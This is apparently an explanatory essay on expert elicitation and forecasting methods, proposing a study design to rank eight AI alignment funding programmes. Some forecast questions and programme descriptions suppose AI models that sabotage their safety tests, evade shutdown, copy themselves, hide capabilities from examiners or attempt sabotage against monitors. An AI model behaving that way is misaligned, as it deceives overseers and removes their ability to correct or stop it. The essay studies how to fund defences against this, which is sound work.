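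In theory, the method rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes an intervention works will expect more people to agree with her than a typical respondent expects. She should therefore think that her honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. This argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, and a panel of a dozen AI researchers meets neither condition. Karger and colleagues cite online experiments in which the method made people's answers more honest.

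The "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same information to choose the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. In the example, that answer is "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule works here because people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to say Philadelphia, while people who believe it is Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested the rule on questions with known answers and found that it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

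The rule works only if some people know the right answer and understand why others get it wrong. Nobody on an AI safety panel knows whether interpretability research will prevent a catastrophe. People's predictions of one another may also depend mainly on whom they talk to. Suppose 30% of a panel thinks that interpretability would greatly reduce risk. Most of their colleagues agree with them, so they predict that 60% of the panel will say so, while everyone else predicts 30%. The average prediction is 39%. The actual share is lower, so the rule's answer is that interpretability would not greatly reduce risk, even though the gap exists only because its supporters have like-minded colleagues.

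### Coherence checks

Coherence checks test whether all of one person's probabilities can be right at once. One check is useful for distant outcomes because it requires only that her current probability equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, point out that someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. If she gave a 30% chance, those cases alone would contribute at least 30% × 1% = 0.3% to the average, three times her current estimate.

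A similar check applies to conditional forecasts. As in the biorisk study, the overall risk should be the average of the risks with and without an earlier event, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 1%. She gives a 20% chance that a model will fail an important safety test, and says the risk would then be 10%. The failed test contributes 20% × 10% = 2%, which is more than her total. At least one of her numbers must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Raising the 1% to 3% or cutting the 10% to 4% would each make her answers consistent, so the organisers should ask for her reasons before they let her correct the numbers.

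People can also give inconsistent answers when only the format changes. In a survey of the public from the tournament report, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In a comment below the institute's announcement, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who had often thought about the risks before, and among superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Organisers could easily test this by asking half of a panel for odds and the other half for percentages.

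### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a distant outcome to events that people will observe much sooner. The organisers start with a question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and look for an early event that would change an expert's answer. The expert estimates how likely that event is, then forecasts the distant outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The organisers add further branches by asking what would next change her forecast in each case. The Forecasting Research Institute has used AI experts' forecasts to look for the trees most informative about AI risk.

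Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10%. Her tree might look like this:

| A company discovers by 2029 that a model it released had sabotaged its safety tests | Regulators make the company withdraw the model | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 30% |
| No | Does not arise | 75% | 6% |

The average risk across the branches is 10%, as coherence requires. The discovery would raise her estimate to 22%, before she knew how regulators would respond.

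Organisers can rank early events by their value of information, which is how much learning the answer would reduce an expert's uncertainty on average. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The value of learning whether the company makes the discovery is

*H*(10%) − [25% × *H*(22%) + 75% × *H*(6%)] = 0.325 − 0.302 = 0.023,

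or about 7% of her original uncertainty. The discovery would more than double her estimate, but it probably won't happen, and she would still be unsure about the catastrophe if it did.

In 2029 the organisers could score the expert's 25% forecast of the discovery and check whether she changed her estimate to 22% or 6%, as she had said she would. They still couldn't score either of those estimates. An expert could predict every early event correctly and still be wrong about what those events imply for the catastrophe.

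### What the two sides of the AI debate expect to learn by 2030

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people concerned about AI risk discuss it with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

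The median estimate in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion did not cause all of this movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's main arguments.

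Participants suggested events that might change their minds by 2030. They then estimated how likely each one was and what they would think of the risk if the event happened. The table gives the medians for five of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
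| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. This doesn't show what evidence would persuade those people, though it is reasonable to learn from people one trusts. Some popular topics hardly mattered. For example, learning whether US economic growth had averaged at least 4% a year would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

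The first event in the table did the most to narrow the gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. Blake's estimate would barely change whether or not evaluators found the dangerous abilities. If they did, Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap between the two to 30.3 percentage points. If they didn't by the end of 2030, hers would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

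Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The team combined these into 22.2%, which makes the expected gap

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than the original 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, but their figures for this pair imply about 4.5%.

Even that small reduction depends on whose probability of the finding the analyst uses. If Yael is coherent, she expects her own estimate to stay at 22.9% on average, and Blake's hardly changes, so she should expect the gap not to narrow, while Blake should expect it to narrow by 1.8 points. The expected convergence comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Better questions are possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive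 economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Whether or not the growth occurs, they will nearly agree afterwards, and both can expect this. None of the questions the participants suggested came close to this for the typical pair.

The team asked about each event separately, so several surprises together could close more of the gap. Some of the concerned participants thought the evaluators' finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others thought it would mean that evaluations were working well enough to catch problems in time.

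Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. A few years of events are unlikely to settle a difference of four centuries, so the funder will probably have to choose between her three proposals while the two sides still disagree.

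## How could a study rank alignment interventions?

None of the surveys of AI experts has combined these methods to rank alignment interventions, meaning work that helps AI systems do what their developers intend or catches them when they don't. Each part of the design proposed below has a precedent in another field or in AI forecasting, but nobody has tested the parts together.

### Eight programmes with the same budget

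A funder can't buy "interpretability", but she can pay for a programme with a budget, an end date and a stated result. The organisers would describe eight such programmes, each costing $10 million and running from July 2027 to June 2030. They could draw candidates from the 105 research areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed and from *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers evaluations, the risk of losing control of AI, and the design and verification of AI systems. One possible set is:

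| Programme | Result due by June 2030 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | A method that detects deliberate false statements from a model's internal activity, even in models it was not built on |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Outside testers check every leading model for the ability to escape human control before its release |
| Incident reporting | Companies tell a confidential office when their models act against instructions |
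| Monitoring of AI agents | A free monitoring system that catches nine in ten sabotage attempts in tests, with few false alarms |
| Hidden capabilities | A test that reveals abilities a model conceals when people examine it |
| Scalable oversight | A training method that lets people and weaker models reliably judge the work of stronger ones |
| Deliberately flawed models | A public collection of models with planted faults, on which researchers can try out safety methods |
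| Theory of training | A mathematical account that predicts when training will give a model unintended goals |

The confidential office follows a suggestion in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants pointed to NASA's system for aviation safety reports, which exists because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators.

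Every programme needs the same comparison case, in which the funder doesn't make the grant, the $10 million leaves the field, and everyone else carries on with their announced plans. The organisers would attach a page listing those plans, because a grant for a monitoring system achieves little if two companies are about to release one anyway.

### What the experts would estimate

The study would estimate how much each intervention changes the probability of a named harm by 2050. The organisers could define the harm as the Forecasting Research Institute does, as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The choice of harm affects the ranking. Forecasters on the institute's panel most often expected smaller AI disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so a panel thinking of those disasters might well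 rank incident reporting above research on deceptive models.

Experts would answer separately for slow and rapid AI progress. The institute's scenarios are a good starting point, but they need testing. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel, describes a rapid scenario in which by 2030 AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and finds cures for cancer. An expert might expect some of these and not others. One reader also objected that the announcement had misreported the panel's answers about the scenarios. Organisers should ask a few people to explain each scenario in their own words before the study, and should publish the exact questions with the results.

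For each programme, an expert would give four estimates: the chance that someone achieves the stated result by the end date without the grant, the chance with it, and the share of the risk that the result would remove under slow and under rapid progress. The reduction in each scenario is then

baseline risk × (chance with grant − chance without it) × share of risk removed.

Everyone would use the same baseline risks, such as the institute's medians of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, since a shared baseline doesn't affect the order within a scenario. As with the nuclear survey, the analyst should calculate the full product for each expert before combining the answers. Morgan gives similar advice in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* for all non-linear models, including any that multiply estimates together.

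Eight programmes with four estimates each make 32 questions. Three more about pairs of programmes bring the total to 35, the most that Hanea and Nane's advice on calibration questions covers. Keeping to 35 requires assuming that the grant changes the chance of success equally in both scenarios. That could be wrong if AI does years of research in days, because somebody may then reach the result without the grant. A pilot should check whether experts think the difference between scenarios matters enough to justify more questions.

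*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that experts might observe directly. The two questions about achieving the result meet this standard, because someone can check in 2030 whether the monitoring system exists and works. But no rewording would make the share of catastrophic risk removed directly observable.

### A panel in which no field ranks itself

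O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written papers that exemplified each research area, so many invitees had a stake in the areas they knew best. A ranking study also needs such experts' knowledge, but it should limit their influence on their own field's score.

A panel of 16 could include one specialist in each of the eight programmes, four people from computer security, AI companies and regulation, and four superforecasters. Participants could qualify as experts under Saeri and colleagues' standard of either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Morgan advises covering every major school of thought rather than drawing a representative sample. The panel should therefore include someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe and someone who thinks that much alignment research speeds up dangerous AI.

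Everyone would estimate every programme, so that no field ranks higher just because its raters are more generous. One enthusiast could still shift an average. If 15 people say that a programme would remove 2% of the risk and its specialist says 20%, the average is 3.1%, which could lift the programme several places in the ranking. The main result should therefore leave out specialists' estimates for their own programmes. Specialists would still explain the evidence to the group, and the organisers would also publish the results with those estimates included. A specialist could also mark down rival programmes, so the analyst should check whether removing all of any one person's estimates changes the order.

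The panel would follow the IDEA protocol, with experts answering privately before and after a discussion. It would also help to copy Morgan, who usually takes a junior colleague to his interviews with experts. The colleague has just reviewed the literature, has no reputation to defend, and can point out when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten that work and changes her answer. More often she knows it and explains why she distrusts it, and the organisers can record her reason.

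### Calibration questions for alignment

The organisers can create calibration questions by paying a team to run an experiment and asking the panel to predict the outcome, instead of waiting for suitable results to appear. The five sample questions below show the range, with square brackets where a real study would name a paper, model or company. An expert would give her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each.

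| Question | Answer due | How closely it resembles the target questions |
|---|---|---|
| In [a published experiment], a monitoring system caught a stated share of an AI agent's sabotage attempts. What share will it catch when an independent team repeats the experiment with the same rate of false alarms? | 3 months | Close to the question of whether a programme will achieve its result |
| A lie-detection method built on models from two companies will face [three models] from other companies. By how many percentage points will its accuracy exceed that of a method that reads only the models' answers? | 3 months | The closest, because it asks what difference a safety method makes |
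| What score will the next flagship model from [a company] get on [a published safety evaluation]? | 2 to 6 months | Moderate: it tests knowledge of trends in AI models, not of what a grant would change |
| How many of [12 named companies] will publish an outside test for sabotage before their next major release? | 6 months | Close to the question of whether companies will cooperate, which evaluations and reporting depend on |
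| What total losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2026 will the FBI report? | When the FBI publishes its annual figures | Distant: it concerns harm from a neighbouring risk, and the past trend gives much of the answer |

The last question has a useful benchmark. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025. For 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

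Five questions are not enough to set experts' weights. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of scoring higher for statistical accuracy on five questions and a 14% chance on ten. The study would need at least 15 questions, perhaps three of each kind, on experiments and companies that have as little in common as possible.

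The wording of the questions needs more checking than organisers might expect. Wen and colleagues found that the most common error in their collection of research results was a mistake about which result counted as better. A high rate of successful attacks, for example, is a good result for a paper proposing an attack but a bad one for a paper proposing a defence. The share of sampled answers that were wrong fell from 11% in their first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth. Someone writing a question about a monitoring system could easily make a similar mistake and confuse the share of attacks the system catches with the share it misses.

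Before the scored questions, experts could practise on the data behind *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, which contain 11,488 pairs of research ideas with known results on 724 public leaderboards. Organisers shouldn't use these pairs for scoring, because experts may have read the papers behind them and because picking the better of two ideas is a different task from stating a range.

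The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking winners, so it may be that nobody on the panel will do well on questions about experiments. The Classical Model partly solves this problem, because an expert who knows she can't predict a replication can still score well by giving suitably wide ranges. The organisers would then learn which experts recognise the limits of their knowledge, but not which experts know what research will work.

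None of the five questions tests how well experts estimate the share of catastrophic risk that a result would remove, so performance weights are harder to justify for that estimate. The organisers should calculate one ranking with equal weights and another with performance weights, and commit beforehand to publishing both rankings.

### An example with two interventions and three experts

Suppose three experts have estimated how much of the risk two programmes, X and Y, would remove. The figures are invented, and probably larger than a $10 million programme could achieve. The last row gives the chance that X removes more risk than Y, which the analyst calculates from each expert's full distributions.

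| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: relative risk reduction | 10% | 2% | 3% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Y: relative risk reduction | 4% | 9% | 12% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Chance that X ranks first | 75% | 20% | 15% | 37% | 64% |

With equal weights, X scores (10 + 2 + 3)/3 = 5.0% and Y scores (4 + 9 + 12)/3 = 8.3%. Performance weights reverse the order using the same estimates, with X at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4% and Y at 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0%.

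The combined chance that X ranks first is the weighted average of the chances the experts give it. A simulation gives the same figure if each run takes both values from the same expert, as in the ransomware model.

X leads only if Expert 1 has more than 54% to 60% of the weight, depending on how the other two share the rest. Performance weights can easily change enough to put Expert 1 below that threshold. In a study labelled "Eudisp", which Cooke reports, eight experts answered 23 calibration questions, and the top two had weights of 77% and 23%, much like those in the example. When Cooke removed one question at a time and recalculated, the top expert's weight varied from 41% to 100%, and it fell below 54% in three of the 23 cases. If Experts 1 and 2 in the example had weights of 41% and 59%, X would score 5.3% and Y 7.0%, so a change that large, caused by deleting a single question, would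 reverse the ranking.

The organisers should publish both the performance-weighted and the equal-weighted results, along with the chance that each programme ranks first and the individual answers. The performance-weighted result alone would put X first without showing that two of the three experts preferred Y, while the equal-weighted result alone would hide that the expert with by far the best record preferred X. The organisers should also say which programme each expert works on. If Expert 1 were the specialist in X, the rule about specialists would remove her answer of 10%. X's performance-weighted score would then depend on Expert 2 alone and fall to 2%, and Y would lead under both methods.

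### Does a ranking claim too much precision?

Readers may mistake a figure such as 8.4% for a measurement and forget that it depends on the opinions of two people. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had a similar worry, that adding detail to a model with poor data could give a false sense of accuracy. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and would use it only when the best available research will still leave too much unknown by the time a decision is due. Like Colson and Cooke, he doubts that anyone can predict outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour.

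Avoiding numbers would only hide the experts' disagreements. Morgan reports that when senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could cover varied among them by four orders of magnitude.

The ranking may also be more reliable than the estimates behind it. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can produce very different figures for annual damage and still rank the same interventions as most valuable, which they consider a good sign. Organisers could therefore round the estimates heavily and publish groups instead of individual ranks. They could treat two programmes as tied unless one has, say, at least an 80% chance of being better under both weightings. X and Y are tied by that rule.

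If nobody has the relevant expertise, even the groups will be meaningless. The organisers can't rule this out, but they could look for signs of it by asking the same experts about four of the programmes again a month after the study, in different words. If an expert's new ranking differs from her old one as much as it differs from a colleague's, her answers contain little stable judgment. The organisers should commit in advance to publishing the answers without a ranking if this is true of most of the panel.

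### Programmes that overlap or need each other

The two top-ranked programmes may not be the best pair for a funder to spend $20 million on. Suppose monitoring alone would remove 6% of the risk, incident reporting 5% and evaluations 4%. Monitoring and reporting would mostly catch the same cases, so together they would remove only 7%. Monitoring and evaluations would catch different cases and together remove 10%, so the funder should choose them even though evaluations rank third.

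Other programmes have little value on their own. Evaluations, for example, do little without a rule against releasing models that fail them, and that rule works only if the tests are good. The comparison case should therefore specify whether such a rule exists.

Eight programmes make 28 pairs and 247 combinations of two or more, far too many to ask about. Assuming that the programmes are all independent would be easier but hard to defend. Jackson and colleagues criticise risk models for assuming that their inputs are independent, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others. As a compromise, the analyst could ask the panel to nominate pairs after the first round, then ask about the three nominated most often. The analyst would treat the remaining pairs as independent and check whether the funder's choice would change if the programmes in those pairs overlapped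 heavily.

### Harmful side effects

Research on hidden capabilities might teach developers how to bring out dangerous abilities, and a collection of flawed models could help someone who wants to build one. An expert who expects a benefit on average may still see a serious chance of harm. If she gives a programme a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 4% and a 10% chance of raising it by 20%, the expected reduction is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6%. A programme certain to cut the risk by 1.6% would get the same score, but many funders would prefer the certain one.

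The form should accept negative numbers and ask each expert for the chance that the programme increases the risk. The organisers would publish this chance next to the ranking. If it exceeded a limit set in advance, such as 10%, the programme would need a plan to prevent the harm before receiving money.

### Work that is hard to describe

The design favours programmes whose results can be described in a sentence. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year horizon puts slow work at a disadvantage, and a three-year programme has nearly the same problem. The theory of training might rank last of the eight and still be the best use of $50 million over ten years. The organisers could ask about a ten-year version in a separate session, but they can't describe in advance the result of a discovery that nobody has imagined.

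Impressive descriptions can also mislead. In one test by Wen and colleagues, human experts compared pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had done worse, and they often picked the complex one. To reduce this effect, one person should write all eight descriptions in the same plain style and at the same length. In the pilot, half of the participants could read an alternative description of one programme. If the programme's rank depends on which version people read, its description needs more work.

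These steps don't fully answer the objection. A funder who gave all her money to the top of the list would gradually teach researchers to propose whatever scores well. She could guard against this by using the ranking for perhaps 80% of her budget and giving the rest to able people whose ideas don't fit the form.

### How long would the ranking last?

On 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but an expert who answered a week after the survey closed might well have given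 a higher figure.

One remedy is to repeat the study. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey wave that returned to a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. But a fixed schedule can be too slow in some years and wasteful in others. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changed, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model or the failure of one of the risk model's main assumptions.

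For this to work, the organisers have to record the assumptions behind each estimate. For example, most experts might rate monitoring highly because AI agents write out their reasoning in readable English. If a leading company then stopped building agents that way, the organisers would know to ask about monitoring again right away, and could keep the other seven estimates. Murray and colleagues go further and tie their estimates to AI models' test scores, so that a new score updates the result without a new panel. Every ranking should also have an expiry date, and 12 months seems long at the current pace of AI development.

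### When is more information worth its cost?

The funder could act on the ranking now, ask the experts more questions or pay for an experiment. More information is valuable to her only if it could change what she funds.

Suppose she has $10 million to spend on X or Y and thinks each of the three experts is equally likely to be right. If she decides now, she chooses Y and expects to remove 8.3% of the risk. If she could first learn which expert was right, she would choose X if it was Expert 1 and Y otherwise, and would expect to remove (10 + 9 + 12)/3 = 10.3%. Perfect information is therefore worth 2 percentage points. Removing 2 points at Y's rate of 8.3 points for $10 million would cost $2.4 million, so she should spend no more than that on further research into this choice. If she instead gives the experts weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the same calculation gives 1.4 points, or about $1.7 million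 at X's rate.

Real experiments are less informative than that. Suppose a trial would test whether X's method works on models it was not built for. The trial has an 80% chance of success if Expert 1 is right and a 20% chance if either of the other two experts is right.

| Result of the trial | Chance | X would remove | Y would remove | Funder chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40% | 7.5% | 6.2% | X |
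| Failure | 60% | 3.3% | 9.8% | Y |

If she runs the trial and follows the result, she expects to remove 0.4 × 7.5 + 0.6 × 9.8 ≈ 8.9% of the risk, about 0.5 percentage points more than if she chose Y now. That gain is worth about $640,000, so the trial would be worth running at $300,000 but not at $1 million. This assumes that one of the three experts is right. If all of them could be wrong, the trial might be worth more or less. Its result would also provide a check on the panel's forecasts, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for risk models.

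More elicitation is the better choice when experts disagree because they read a question differently or because one of them knows something the others don't. A two-hour call may settle the disagreement for a few thousand dollars. If they disagree about whether a method will work on new models, the experiment is the better choice, because more discussion may only bring their answers closer together. To find out which uncertainties matter most, organisers could borrow an exercise from Morgan. He gives experts a card for each factor and has them sort the cards twice, first by how strongly the factor affects the outcome and then by how much it adds to their uncertainty.

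Information that is valuable for understanding AI risk can be much less useful for choosing between X and Y. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), eight forecasters rated questions drawn from interviews with 24 people by how informative the answers would be about the risk of extinction from AI. The interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative one was about AI causing large-scale deaths with an ineffectual response, and it provided 6.3% of the maximum information a question could provide. But an answer that only raised the funder's estimate of the overall risk would not change her choice between X and Y, though it might persuade her to spend more on AI safety in total.

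The interviews and question-writing also took a lot of labour, and McCaslin and colleagues would reserve the full process for important topics with large research budgets. A funder with $10 million to allocate could start with the two or three highest-ranked programmes and look for a cheap experiment for which their supporters predict different results. If every expert already ranks one programme first and no affordable experiment could change that, she should fund that programme without consulting them further.
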